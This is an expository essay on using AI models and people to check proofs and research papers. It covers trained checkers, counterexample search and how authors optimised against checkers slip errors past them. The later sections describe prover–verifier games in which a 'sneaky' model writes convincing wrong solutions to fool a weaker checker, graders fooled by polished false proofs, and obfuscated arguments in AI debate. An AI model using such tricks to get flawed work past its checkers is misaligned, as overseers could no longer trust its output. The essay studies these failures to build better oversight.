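The rule does badly when false rejections have to be rare. Nie and colleagues found that, with 16 readings, it rejected more than 10% of the valid Putnam and First Proof solutions with both models they tried. On Hard2Verify, however, GPT-5-mini caught 83% of the flawed solutions this way without rejecting any valid ones. Cleaner labels may be part of the reason, since Nie and colleagues had rechecked the dataset and found that five of the 42 solutions labeled valid were flawed.

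OSVerify is also pessimistic, because one substantial error is enough to reject a solution. But it collects many votes on whether that error is real. This makes sense because a flawed proof may have only one error for the proposer to find, while the validator votes are all on the same specific objection.

### Training a checker

Training can make a model better at finding errors, but an obvious way to reward it has a flaw. Yang and colleagues rewarded a model when its final verdict on a proof matched the label. With only two possible verdicts, a model that guesses is right about half the time, so this reward often reinforces bad reasoning.

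Answer length caused another problem. A common training rule gives every answer the same total weight, however long it is. Suppose a model writes two answers, a 100-word endorsement and a 900-word diagnosis of an error. Each gets half of the weight, so a word in the endorsement counts nine times as much as a word in the diagnosis. If the endorsement is right, the model learns to endorse. If every word gets equal weight instead, the diagnosis gets 90% of the total and the model learns to ramble. Yang and colleagues used a mixture of the two rules, which in this example would give the endorsement 34% and the diagnosis 66%. They also had another model throw out answers with repetitive or incoherent reasoning, even if the verdict was right.

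The training set contained about 21,000 labelled proofs. Each label required three models to agree unanimously over five judgments, and people then audited samples from each type of proof. On 238 human-labelled proofs, the largest trained model's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.4%. Accepting every proof would have scored 59%.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 AI-written proofs of competition problems, graded by 13 experienced competitors. After training on it, a small model with 8 billion parameters judged proofs with 88.1% accuracy, close to GPT-5's 90.8%. Accuracy combines detection of flawed proofs with false rejection of correct ones, so an editor can't tell from either figure how many flawed proofs would get through.

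### Handing the list to a person

A model's objections can also go to a human, who decides whether the proof is correct. After graders had marked several hundred proofs for the Open Proof Corpus, Dekoninck and colleagues started giving them a summary of each proof, written by the model o4-mini. The summaries pointed out possible gaps and missing steps, but the model was told not to give a verdict. Graders reported that the summaries made them considerably faster and more accurate at detecting errors.

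Graders may simply defer to the model. To test for this, Dekoninck and colleagues compared how often the graders agreed with o4-mini's verdicts before and after the summaries were introduced. They found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries had caused no bias.

That conclusion is too strong. If the summaries helped graders find errors that o4-mini had correctly identified, agreement should have risen even without deference. Flat agreement could mean that the summaries had little effect or that several effects cancelled out. The mix of problems also changed during the project. Dekoninck and colleagues sensibly left the summaries out of experiments in which an AI judge had selected the proofs.

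Two people graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of those. If graders err independently, each is wrong about 5% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error. If both overlooked the same error, that would count as agreement, and a summary that omits the error could make both more likely to overlook it.

Authors can also receive the objections before they submit. The Symposium on the Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, tried this in November 2025 with a Google system now called the Paper Assistant Tool. *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* (Woodruff) explains that authors could choose whether to take part and that the committee selecting papers would not see the feedback. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*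 (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports an opt-in rate of more than 80% among papers submitted by the end of the experiment.

Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, report the answers of 124 STOC authors to a survey:

- 97% would use the tool again.
- 55.8% found its feedback mostly or entirely grounded in fact.
- 11.6% said it had found a significant gap in their theory, meaning one that took more than an hour to fix.

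One team had to rewrite or add seven or eight pages because of a simple bug that it had missed for months. At ICML, a machine learning conference, 35.4% of 733 respondents reported a significant theoretical gap.

Almost everyone wanted to use the tool again, even though 44% didn't say that its feedback was mostly grounded. Authors know their own proofs, so they can dismiss a bad objection quickly, and the objection can't get their paper rejected. A referee would need longer to dismiss it. The survey doesn't measure the tool's detection rate, because nobody knows what it missed. Authors who liked the tool may also have been more likely to respond.

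Jayaram and colleagues tested a later version of the tool on 26 mathematics and computer science papers from SPOT, a collection of papers with errors that led to corrections or retractions. The papers contained 29 known errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them in a single reading, and the full tool, running on the same model, found 26. The tool divides a paper into segments, uses more computation on the harder ones, and finally removes duplicates and checks for invented references. Jayaram and colleagues don't report how many false alarms it raised on these papers.

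### Invented errors and paid error hunts

Some checkers raise mostly real objections. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 search published AI papers for mistakes, then used a second call to remove false alarms. They checked 316 of the remaining objections by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%, but considered only 86 of the confirmed mistakes potentially substantive. The system found 60% of the 90 errors they planted in copies of their own papers.

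Paying people to find errors can produce much worse results. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, began paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine by early July, and about 20% were worthless AI-generated text. The developers ended the payments in January 2026. They explained that payment gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems, as quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

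AI was only part of the problem. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* reports that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. But bad reports took almost no effort to send, and curl's developers had to investigate them. According to LWN, Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. Bans didn't work well either, because people could open new accounts.

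The ERROR programme, which started at the University of Bern in February 2024, hires specialists to check influential papers, mostly in the social and behavioural sciences. Malte Elson, one of its founders, says in an article quoted by Slashdot that reviewers get a base rate of up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that grows with the size of the errors they find. Authors get 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds no errors or only minor ones. Reviewers have less reason to invent errors because ERROR pays them even if they find none. ERROR also chooses its reviewers, so it can stop hiring anyone who invents errors.

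Giving credit only for confirmed errors is therefore necessary but not enough. Bug bounties like curl's work that way, and a guess with a 5% chance of success is worth sending if it takes no effort and carries no penalty. Suppose a checker earns one point for a confirmed error and loses c points for a false alarm. Reporting an objection then raises the checker's expected score only if the chance that it is real exceeds c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% when c = 1 and 80% when c = 4.

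Such a penalty is easy to use when training a model. With people, an editor could ask for a deposit and refund it if the error is real. But a high penalty also discourages honest reports of subtle errors, and it works only if someone can confirm whether a reported error is real. Requiring checkers to identify the exact step that fails and explain why would at least make each report quicker to judge.

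Running a model many times creates the same burden for experts. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that lists ten possible issues each time it reads a paper, with a 10% chance that one of them is critical. Ten readings produce about a hundred issues, and someone has to go through them all to find one that matters. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a set of AI tools for economic theory, treats every objection from the checker as a lead rather than a verdict, but notes that sorting the leads can also introduce mistakes.

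### Blind spots shared by author and checker

A false alarm takes time to examine, but a blind spot shared by the author and the checker is worse because it produces no objection to examine. Shared blind spots help explain the "cognitive wells" described earlier, since the grader usually runs on the same model as the solver. Dang and colleagues suspect that the revisions also contribute, because the solver repairs only what the grader flags. They therefore limit the grader's feedback to a short list of mistakes, some phrased as questions.

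Some failures come from the checker's instructions instead. In another system that Dang and colleagues examined, the grader passed a solution five times in a row although it contained the sentence "I have not found a complete solution." An honest partial result may contain no false step, so a checker looking only for false steps has nothing to report. OSVerify's proposer has a separate category for solutions that don't do everything the problem asks, and uses it only when reading the whole solution.

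Starting the checker in a fresh context, without the author's notes or earlier conversation, removes one source of bias. *QED* (2026), which describes a system that writes proofs for open problems, reports that a model checking its own proof in the same session tended to accept its own arguments. Moving the check to a separate call avoided that, but the model still often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs. The paper doesn't give rates for either problem. A new session presumably removes the author's reasoning but not the tendencies that produced it.

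Repeated checks don't help with those habits. Suppose a model catches 60% of all flaws in one reading but always misses a particular 20%. It then has a 75% chance per reading of catching each of the other flaws. Three readings by this model catch 79% of all flaws, compared with 94% for three fully independent readings, and no number of readings by this model can catch more than 80%. A fourth reading adds about one percentage point if the same model does it, but about eight if it is done by a different model of the same strength that can catch half of the flaws the first always misses.

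It is unclear how much it helps to use a different model as the checker, because models often learn from similar material and sometimes take the same invalid shortcut. The model that writes the best proofs may also not be the best checker. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that a model that can avoid an error in its own proofs can't necessarily detect the same error in someone else's.

Changing the checking procedure may help as much as changing the reader. The 12 rounds of AI review of the Manin constant paper used models from two companies and still missed the mistake, which OSVerify found by searching the proof piece by piece and testing each objection. Kelley's readers were different people with fresh context, but almost all of them missed the same error, probably because they followed the argument as he had laid it out.

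## Searching for counterexamples

A checker searching for counterexamples sets aside the author's argument and tries to build an object that meets all of a claim's conditions but not its conclusion. One such object refutes the claim, and anyone can check the object without trusting the person or model that found it.

### Refuting a step or refuting the theorem

The philosopher Imre Lakatos explored this way of checking in a 1976 book written as a classroom dialogue. The class discusses Euler's formula: for any polyhedron, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The proof involves removing one face, flattening the rest into a network, cutting the network into triangles and taking these away one at a time. Removing each triangle is supposed to leave the total unchanged.

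A student objects by removing a triangle from the middle of the network. One face disappears, but no edges or corners do, so the total drops by one. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample because it refutes a step of the proof. The formula still holds for the cube, and the proof can be repaired by removing triangles from the outside in a suitable order. A global counterexample refutes the theorem itself. One example is a picture frame made of four square bars, which has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, so its total is 0.

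A counterexample can be both local, refuting a step of the proof, and global, refuting the theorem. If it refutes the theorem but none of the written steps, the proof must rely on something the author left out.

The example with one point in each set is a purely local counterexample to Kelley's proof, because it refutes "f maps A_E onto B_O" but not the theorem. Testing the theorem alone would never expose the flaw, so the checker should test the steps first:

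1. Rewrite each lemma, and each claim the author makes without proof, as conditions and a conclusion that one can check on a given instance. Kelley's claim becomes "if f and g are one-to-one and a has an even number of ancestors, then f(a) has an odd number".
2. Try the smallest instances, then extreme ones, such as the endpoints of an interval.
3. Test the theorem on the same instances. This can expose a step that the author never wrote down.
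4. If the theorem fails, follow the failing instance through the proof to find the step that breaks.

### Random and exhaustive tests

Programmers have automated much of the search for counterexamples. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) describes a tool for testing Haskell programs. The user writes a property that should always hold, and the tool tests it on many random inputs.

Suppose a checker tests Kelley's claim this way on sets of five points. A random function from one set to the other is one-to-one only 3.8% of the time. Both f and g must be one-to-one, so only about one random pair in 680 meets the conditions, and nearly all the tests would be wasted. A better generator would shuffle the five points, which always produces a one-to-one function. Claessen and Hughes's QuickCheck lets users write their own generators and look at the distribution of the test data, which would reveal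 the waste.

A program can check every case when the sets are small. Sets of one to four points have only 617 pairs of one-to-one functions in total, but a set of eight points has 1.6 billion.

Nitpick, a tool for the proof assistant Isabelle, searches for counterexamples without checking each candidate one by one. It translates the search into a problem with yes-or-no variables, such as "f sends the first point of A to the second point of B". A standard solver looks for values that make the theorem's assumptions true and its conclusion false. Blanchette and Nipkow write in *Nitpick* that anecdotal evidence suggests most "theorems" people first enter into a proof assistant are false, usually because of a typo or a missing assumption. Users can run the tool on a whole theorem or on a single step.

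### Rare counterexamples

If a claim fails for a fraction f of instances, n independent random tests all miss the failure with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ.

If a claim fails on 1% of instances, 300 random tests will all miss the failure about 5% of the time. If it fails on 0.1%, the same number of tests will miss it 74% of the time. To reduce the chance of a miss to 5%, the checker needs about 3/f tests, where f is the fraction of instances on which the claim fails. A failure that affects one instance in a million therefore requires about three million tests.

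The fraction f also depends on how the checker generates instances. For Kelley's claim, f is 100% on finite sets, but it would be zero if the checker generated only infinite sequences without cycles.

Pólya's conjecture is the standard warning that a false claim can pass many numerical checks. It states that for every n above 1, at least half of the whole numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Up to 10, these are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8, which is exactly half. The conjecture first fails at n = 906,150,257, so a checker who drew random values of n below 900 million would never find a failure. Brian Haselgrove disproved it in 1958 by a theoretical argument, before anyone had found a specific n at which it fails.

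Other counterexamples are hard to find because they have to satisfy many conditions at once. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches space near each point, and wherever it isn't zero, the map can be undone locally. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map can be undone, so it never sends two points to the same place.

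On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, crediting the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to it. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the counterexample in Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the same day as the announcement.

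Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) why a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find this map. Its three polynomials have degree seven, so the determinant could have about 1,300 coefficients besides the constant. All of these must be zero, but each polynomial has at most 120 coefficients to adjust.

In hindsight, the counterexample can be described more simply as a carefully chosen slice of the map that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A cubic polynomial with three different linear factors can be split into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, so the map takes three different pairs to the same product. But if the two factors in a pair share no root, you can still tell which root belongs to which factor after a small change to the product, so multiplication can be undone locally. The conjecture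 is still open in two dimensions.

### How well models find counterexamples

Early benchmarks suggested that models were much better at solving problems than at refuting wrong answers. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) cite REFUTE, a 2025 benchmark in which models could solve about 48% of programming problems but found counterexamples for fewer than 9% of faulty programs. On CounterMATH, a set of 1,216 university mathematics problems from the same year, the best large model scored 60.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision and recall.

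Those results are out of date. Zouak and colleagues made new false claims by removing one hypothesis from textbook theorems in algebra and analysis. For each claim, a small program checks whether a proposed counterexample meets the remaining hypotheses and violates the conclusion. On 201 of these claims, six commercial DeepSeek and Gemini models found a valid counterexample on the first attempt 42% to 58% of the time.

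Faulty programs provide a harder test. A correct program must give the right output for every legal input, so a single failing input is a counterexample. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Problem Solving*, collected programs from a Chinese competition website where users can submit inputs to make each other's accepted solutions fail. The site checks that the input is legal, then compares the program's output with that of a reference solution. The hard subset of their benchmark, UOJ-Bench, has 1,046 programs that passed every standard test before a user found a failing input. In June 2026, no model found failing inputs for half of these programs with one attempt per program, though repeated sampling raised the success rate above 90% using considerable compute.

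By October the best model tested by Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, broke 77% in one attempt. They also recorded how often each model called the program faulty. Some of the results on the hard programs, for models working without tools, were:

| Model | Called the program faulty | Found an input that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 88% | 11% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 69% | 31% |
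| GLM-5.2 | 77% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 67% |

All of these programs are faulty, so a model that called every program faulty would score 100% in the first column. The small Qwen model looks better than Claude Opus 4.8 on verdicts alone, but it rarely produced a working counterexample.

There is good reason to ask checkers for a counterexample along with each objection. Three competitive programmers reviewed 400 diagnoses by a checker that Deng and colleagues had trained. The checker supplied a working counterexample with 72% of its correct diagnoses, but with only 10% of those that were wrong or empty. Still, 28% of the correct diagnoses lacked one, so an editor shouldn't throw out an objection just because it comes without a counterexample.

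Few experiments test models on the steps of a proof, which is where Kelley's error lies. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to propose counterexamples and another to prove in Lean that they work. Their system refuted 213 of 3,000 intermediate steps from an automated prover's attempts at other problems, with one attempt at each, while the best existing provers refuted 144. Li and colleagues give counts instead of percentages because their test sets contain inaccuracies, so the detection rate is unknown.

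Training a checker only on counterexamples can make it reject true theorems. When Zouak and colleagues trained a small model this way, it labeled 70% of true theorems false. For a true theorem about limits of continuous functions, it produced the functions xⁿ on the interval from 0 to 1, a textbook example that violates one of the theorem's assumptions. The model had learned to imitate counterexamples without learning to recognize when one exists. Further training that rewarded only valid counterexamples largely fixed this, because a wrong counterexample then received no more reward than a report that none was found. Adding partial credit for meeting some of the hypotheses made this training much less effective because it rewarded continued guessing.

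Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, gave GPT models 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent preprints. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55, and 84% of these passed a review by another instance of the same model. No experts checked them, and even a valid counterexample may miss the author's point. In the first two of three rounds, model reviewers judged that about 60% of the accepted counterexamples would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try, which supports starting with small and familiar instances.

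But some of these counterexamples were as trivial as a graph with a single point, and probably worked because the conjecture's author had forgotten to state a condition. The checker can tell such an oversight from a real flaw by excluding the trivial instance and testing again. Kelley's claim would still fail without the one-point sets.

### Four flawed economics papers

Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, tested models on four published papers, each with an error that he had helped to identify or correct. He uploaded each paper and asked about the result in question, usually whether its proof was correct. If the model missed the error, he raised increasingly specific doubts. The main models' first answers were:

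| Paper | Error | Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole, 1985 | The proposition is false | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Kocherlakota, 1992 | A step is false, but the proposition is true | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Miao and Wang, 2018 | "Bubble" doesn't have its standard meaning | Missed | Found | Found |
| Stachurski and Toda, 2019 | The proof needs stronger assumptions | Missed | Missed | Found |

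Kocherlakota's proof relied on the false assumption that a sequence that never settles down must keep making jumps above some fixed size. The sequence sin(√t) is a local counterexample because it swings between −1 and 1 forever, but ever more slowly, so its steps shrink towards zero. ChatGPT found a similar example without help and proved the proposition another way. Toda considers ChatGPT's proof more elegant than the published correction, which he co-wrote.

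There is a global counterexample to Tirole's proposition that, under certain conditions, a model economy has no equilibrium without an asset bubble. In the proof, one quantity shrinks to zero, and Tirole concludes that the interest rate must approach a particular value. But capital could also shrink to zero, sending the interest rate to infinity. The paper has more than 2,000 citations, and the error stood for about 40 years.

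When Toda questioned this inference, ChatGPT agreed that it was unjustified and, after several more prompts, produced a counterexample with a complete proof. Claude's proposed counterexample violated an assumption of the proposition. Gemini kept defending the proof until Toda uploaded the published correction.

Toda concludes that models can check a suspected flaw but can't yet locate one without substantial guidance. ChatGPT's three successes may not contradict this, because corrections or critiques of those papers were already public and the model may have seen them in training. The test on Tirole's paper is the least open to this problem, because the journal published the correction only in May 2026 and Toda switched off ChatGPT's memory and web search, but a working paper with the correction had been online since July 2025.

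The study is small, and it didn't measure false alarms because every paper contained an error. Toda also began by asking the models whether a result was correct instead of telling them to refute each step. Newer models told to refute each step might do better.

### When the search finds nothing

A failed search for counterexamples is weak evidence that a claim is true. Suppose a checker thinks a lemma has a 20% chance of being false, and the search finds counterexamples to two thirds of false lemmas. After an unsuccessful search, the lemma still has about an 8% chance of being false. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a program-checking system that follows this logic by abstaining, instead of passing the program, when a limited search finds no violation.

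A good set of tests can still miss many faulty programs. Xu and colleagues selected 5,060 programs from UOJ that had passed every existing test, favouring problems on which users had often broken accepted solutions. With heavy repeated sampling, one open model found new errors in more than 10% of the programs.

A failed search says least about three kinds of claim:

- Existence claims. If a lemma states that some object has a property, finding one without it refutes nothing. The checker would have to show that every candidate fails.
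- Asymptotic claims. If a lemma holds "for all sufficiently large n", a failure at n = 1,000 doesn't refute it, and success up to a billion doesn't confirm it. Asking the author for an explicit bound makes the claim easier to test.
- Claims about infinite objects. Nitpick replaces infinite collections with finite subsets, as Blanchette and Nipkow explain. For the Schroeder–Bernstein theorem, those are the easy cases, so passing tests would say almost nothing about infinite sets.

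### Vague claims and convenient examples

An author can avoid refutation by making a claim too vague to test. Kelley could have written that f "essentially reverses parity" and then dismissed any counterexample as an exception. The author should therefore say what a counterexample to each lemma would look like. If the author can't, the checker should treat the lemma as unjustified.

An author can also respond to a counterexample by adding conditions that exclude it. In Lakatos's dialogue, some students respond to the picture frame by redefining "polyhedron" so that it no longer counts. This is legitimate if the author also narrows the theorem. To catch an author who narrows only a lemma, the checker should choose instances that meet the theorem's conditions and test whether they also meet the lemma's conditions wherever the proof uses the lemma. *Neuro-Formal Verification* similarly forbids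 a model that is trying to prove a program correct from adding restrictions on the program's inputs.

In the extreme case, the conditions contradict each other, so no instance meets them and the lemma can never fail a test. The checker can detect this by replacing the lemma's conclusion with a statement that is always false. If no test fails even then, none of the tested instances met the conditions.

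Authors can also choose which instances to test. An author could have honestly reported verifying Pólya's conjecture for all n up to 900 million, which would have been impressive evidence even though the conjecture is false. A less honest author could test many instances and report only those that passed. The checker should therefore choose the instances after the author has submitted the proof, and include some with features that the author's examples lack.

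## What happens when authors are optimised to pass the check

Choosing the test instances after submission works well against an author who submits one proof, but a model in training may submit thousands to the same checker, and it learns from every verdict.

Most detection rates have been measured on work by authors who never adapted in this way. Kelley wasn't writing for any particular checker, and the models that wrote the test proofs for Barkallah, Huang, Nie and their colleagues hadn't trained against those researchers' methods. Once authors learn what a checker accepts, it may catch far fewer of their flaws.

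An author can find a checker's weak spots even without training. Suppose a checker catches 90% of flawed proofs, and an author faces a problem it can't solve. A single attempt gets past the checker 10% of the time. If the author writes 16 attempts, runs the checker on each and submits one that passes, a flawed proof gets through 81% of the time, provided the checker's misses are independent.

Optimisation also makes the usual signs of care less reliable. A human author who numbers every step and states the conditions of every theorem has probably thought about them, so careful presentation is some evidence of a careful argument. A model that has learned to present arguments this way because checkers reward it can do so just as easily for a bad argument.

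None of this requires an intent to deceive, because selection keeps whatever passes, including proofs with errors that neither the author nor the checker has noticed. Nobody told the system in Dang and colleagues' example to cheat, yet most of the solutions that its own grader approved were wrong. A flaw looks the same to a reviewer whether or not the author knows about it, but asking the author to flag or confess errors helps only when it does.

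### What graders mistake for care

Graders can rely on the wrong features before anyone trains an author to exploit them. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 435 AI solutions to 145 competition problems on a scale from 0 to 7. They built an automatic grader, ProofGrader, which gives OpenAI's o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme, runs it five times and takes the median score. Its scores differed from the experts' by 0.93 points on average. It scored 10.8% of the solutions more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low.

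To find out why, Ma and colleagues read 50 solutions on which at least two of the five runs had differed from the experts' score by two points or more. Some of the overscored solutions followed the layout of the marking scheme, with the expected sections, lemmas and final condition, but their central claim was false. Others relied on a false claim that ProofGrader treated as unexplained rather than false. In one, the author claimed that an expression is never negative, but counterexamples show that it can be. ProofGrader gave partial credit for the rest of the solution, although the whole method depended on that claim.

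ProofGrader also gave undue credit to elaborate frameworks. One solution used a "height function" to order a set of paths but never established that the paths don't cross, which the proof needed. Reviewers should find the condition that such a construction depends on and test it before giving credit for anything that relies on it.

The reference materials helped o3 a great deal. Without them, it overscored weak proofs by an average of 1.7 points. It gave one Putnam solution full marks without the materials but only one point with them, after noticing that a key inequality fails. Of the 20 solutions whose scores the materials changed most, 80% combined a sophisticated presentation with a fundamental error, though these are extreme cases and the percentage doesn't apply to proofs in general. Referees of new research have no reference solution to compare a proof against.

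None of these solutions came from an author trained against ProofGrader. Ma and colleagues tested a mild form of selection by having ProofGrader choose the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Human experts gave its choices an average of 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 when o3 judged proofs only as correct or incorrect, and 4.62 for the best possible choices. Selection helped because the 16 proofs varied in quality and ProofGrader could usually identify the better ones. In the earlier example, every attempt was flawed, so selection could only find the one whose flaw was hardest to detect. Training can apply much more pressure than a choice among 16, and Ma and colleagues have not yet used ProofGrader to train an author.

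### Prover–verifier games

If authors adapt to a fixed checker, one response is to keep retraining the checker on their latest tricks. A prover–verifier game does this with a helpful author, a misleading author and a weaker checker. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried it at OpenAI on grade-school maths problems. Each round went as follows:

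1. The checker trains on right and wrong solutions that authors wrote in earlier rounds, and learns to score the right ones higher.
2. A much larger model plays both authors. For each problem, an instruction tells it at random to be "helpful" or "sneaky".
3. The helpful author earns a reward for a convincing solution with the right answer, and the sneaky author for a convincing solution with a wrong answer.
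4. The new solutions join the checker's training material, and both models start the next round from their original state.

The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for its batch. A solution that scores at or below average gets −1, whatever its answer. A solution that scores two points above average gets 2 if its answer suits the author's role and −2 if it doesn't.

Another version of the reward, which put the right or wrong answer ahead of the checker's score, worked less well. The helpful and sneaky authors quickly developed different styles, so the checker could probably do well by recognising the style instead of finding the error. Nie and colleagues' trained validator may have taken the same shortcut with official Putnam solutions.

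The checker also had to be the right size. Training worked when the checker had about a thousandth of the author's computing power, but was unstable at a ten-thousandth. A checker as large as the author didn't become harder to fool from round to round, perhaps because an equally capable author can predict its mistakes.

As the checker improved, the sneaky author's errors became harder to see. One late solution concerned two flatmates who split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. The solution was clear and orderly but gave 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. This error raised the paint needed from three gallons to four, and each flatmate's share from $75 to $100. Another late solution contained a more obvious error, giving November 11 days.

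In a separate experiment, Kirchner and colleagues dropped the two roles and rewarded the author only for the checker's score. Training against an early checker eventually drove the share of correct answers below 20%. Nobody had told the author to mislead, so selection alone produced the bad solutions. Checkers that had trained on the resulting mistakes generally took longer to fool.

### What human readers gained, and the cost

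Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected about 16,000 judgments.

Training an author only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to judge. The author began solving each problem in several ways, and later its text became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. The contractors judging the solutions became slower and less accurate.

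In the prover–verifier game, the contractors' accuracy on the helpful author's solutions rose from round to round. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to judge as the original model's, and many more of them were correct. The contractors' accuracy on the sneaky author's solutions fell, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could explain the drop.

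Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the game's helpful author got about 60% of answers right, compared with about 80% for the author trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

The experiment also differs greatly from checking research proofs. The problems were easy, the readers had less than a minute, and a solution counted as correct if its final number was right. Kelley's proof would count as correct by that standard, because the theorem is true. A helpful author could earn full reward for an argument like his, and the checker would learn to accept it. Playing the game with proofs would require reliable labels for whether the arguments are valid, and those are hard to obtain.

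### One model solves, another explains

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the tax by having one model solve the problem and another write the explanation. Kim and Lee built a game around this idea. They first train a solver to get answers right, then leave it unchanged. A "translator" rewrites each solution so that the checker accepts it, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator has the right answer but argues for a wrong one.

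Their theorem describes an idealised game in which the checker commits to a way of scoring and the translators then respond as well as they can. The game is in equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy, exactly when all of the following hold:

- The translator always keeps the solver's answer.
- The checker fully accepts the translator's text whenever that answer is right.
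- The checker fully rejects every text with a wrong answer.

The theorem's proof assumes that a checker that never misjudges an answer is possible, whereas the game is meant to help a weak checker. The theorem also doesn't show that training will reach the equilibrium, and it doesn't guarantee a readable explanation. A checker that knew every answer could look only at the last line, and all three conditions would hold whatever the translator had written above it.

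Kim and Lee tested the game on 1,024 grade-school problems, using small open models. The shares of correct answers were:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The tax disappeared, as one would expect when the translator keeps the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary game may also have done badly because its author had no chance to reason before writing the explanation.

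It is less clear that the explanations became easier to check, because Kim and Lee didn't test them on people. They report that the text generally became shorter and more structured, but structure is one of the features that led ProofGrader to overscore false proofs.

For proofs, requiring a translator only to keep the answer is also too weak. A translator could replace Kelley's proof with Ayala-Rincón and Silva's corrected version and still count as faithful, because the theorem is the same. That would suit a reader who wants a sound proof, but a reviewer judging Kelley's argument would never see the flaw.

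### Debate over a derivation

In a prover–verifier game, the checker has to find the flaw alone, whereas in a debate a second agent argues against the first and looks for flaws on the checker's behalf. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI agents to argue against each other in short statements, after which a human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.

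A debate can narrow a long derivation to a single step for the judge to check. Suppose a proof has 1,024 steps. The author claims that both halves are sound, and the opponent picks the half it thinks is flawed. They repeat this with that half, and after ten rounds one step is left. The judge does very little work, but the opponent has to choose the right half every time.

Kelley's proof would be easy to debate. The opponent would pick the claim that f maps A_E onto B_O, then pick the reason given for it, "one more ancestor", and then give the example with one point in each set.

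Kelley might reply that he meant to count ancestors with repeats, so that a point on a cycle has infinitely many. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments in which human debaters did this, making vague statements and settling on a meaning only after a challenge. Their remedy for AI debaters is to save a copy of the debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can then question the copy, which has no information about which part of the argument is in dispute. Here, the opponent would ask the copy how many ancestors the point a has in the example. If it answers "two", the claim about A_E fails. If it answers "infinitely many", the opponent can show that this contradicts the written definition.

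### When nobody can find the flaw

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano also found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, but in which neither could find the error. They called this an obfuscated argument, and they couldn't fix the problem.

For example, suppose an author argues that 91 is prime by claiming that no number from 2 to 5 divides it and that no number from 6 to 9 does. The opponent refutes the second claim by trying 7. Now replace 91 with the product of two enormous primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors, so the author and the opponent both know that one of the claims about ranges is false. But to say which one, the opponent would have to find a factor, and no known method does that in a reasonable time.

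The judge can't automatically side with an opponent who says "there is a flaw somewhere, but I can't find it", because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument. If the judge instead tests 30 steps at random, and only one of the argument's 1,024 steps is wrong, the judge will miss it 97% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the prime example would defeat debate in practice, because an honest debater could explain why a missing factor is so much harder to find than a mistake in the proof of the primality test. They worry more about the physics questions in their experiments. For all of these, they could construct obfuscated arguments that they couldn't distinguish from honest ones.

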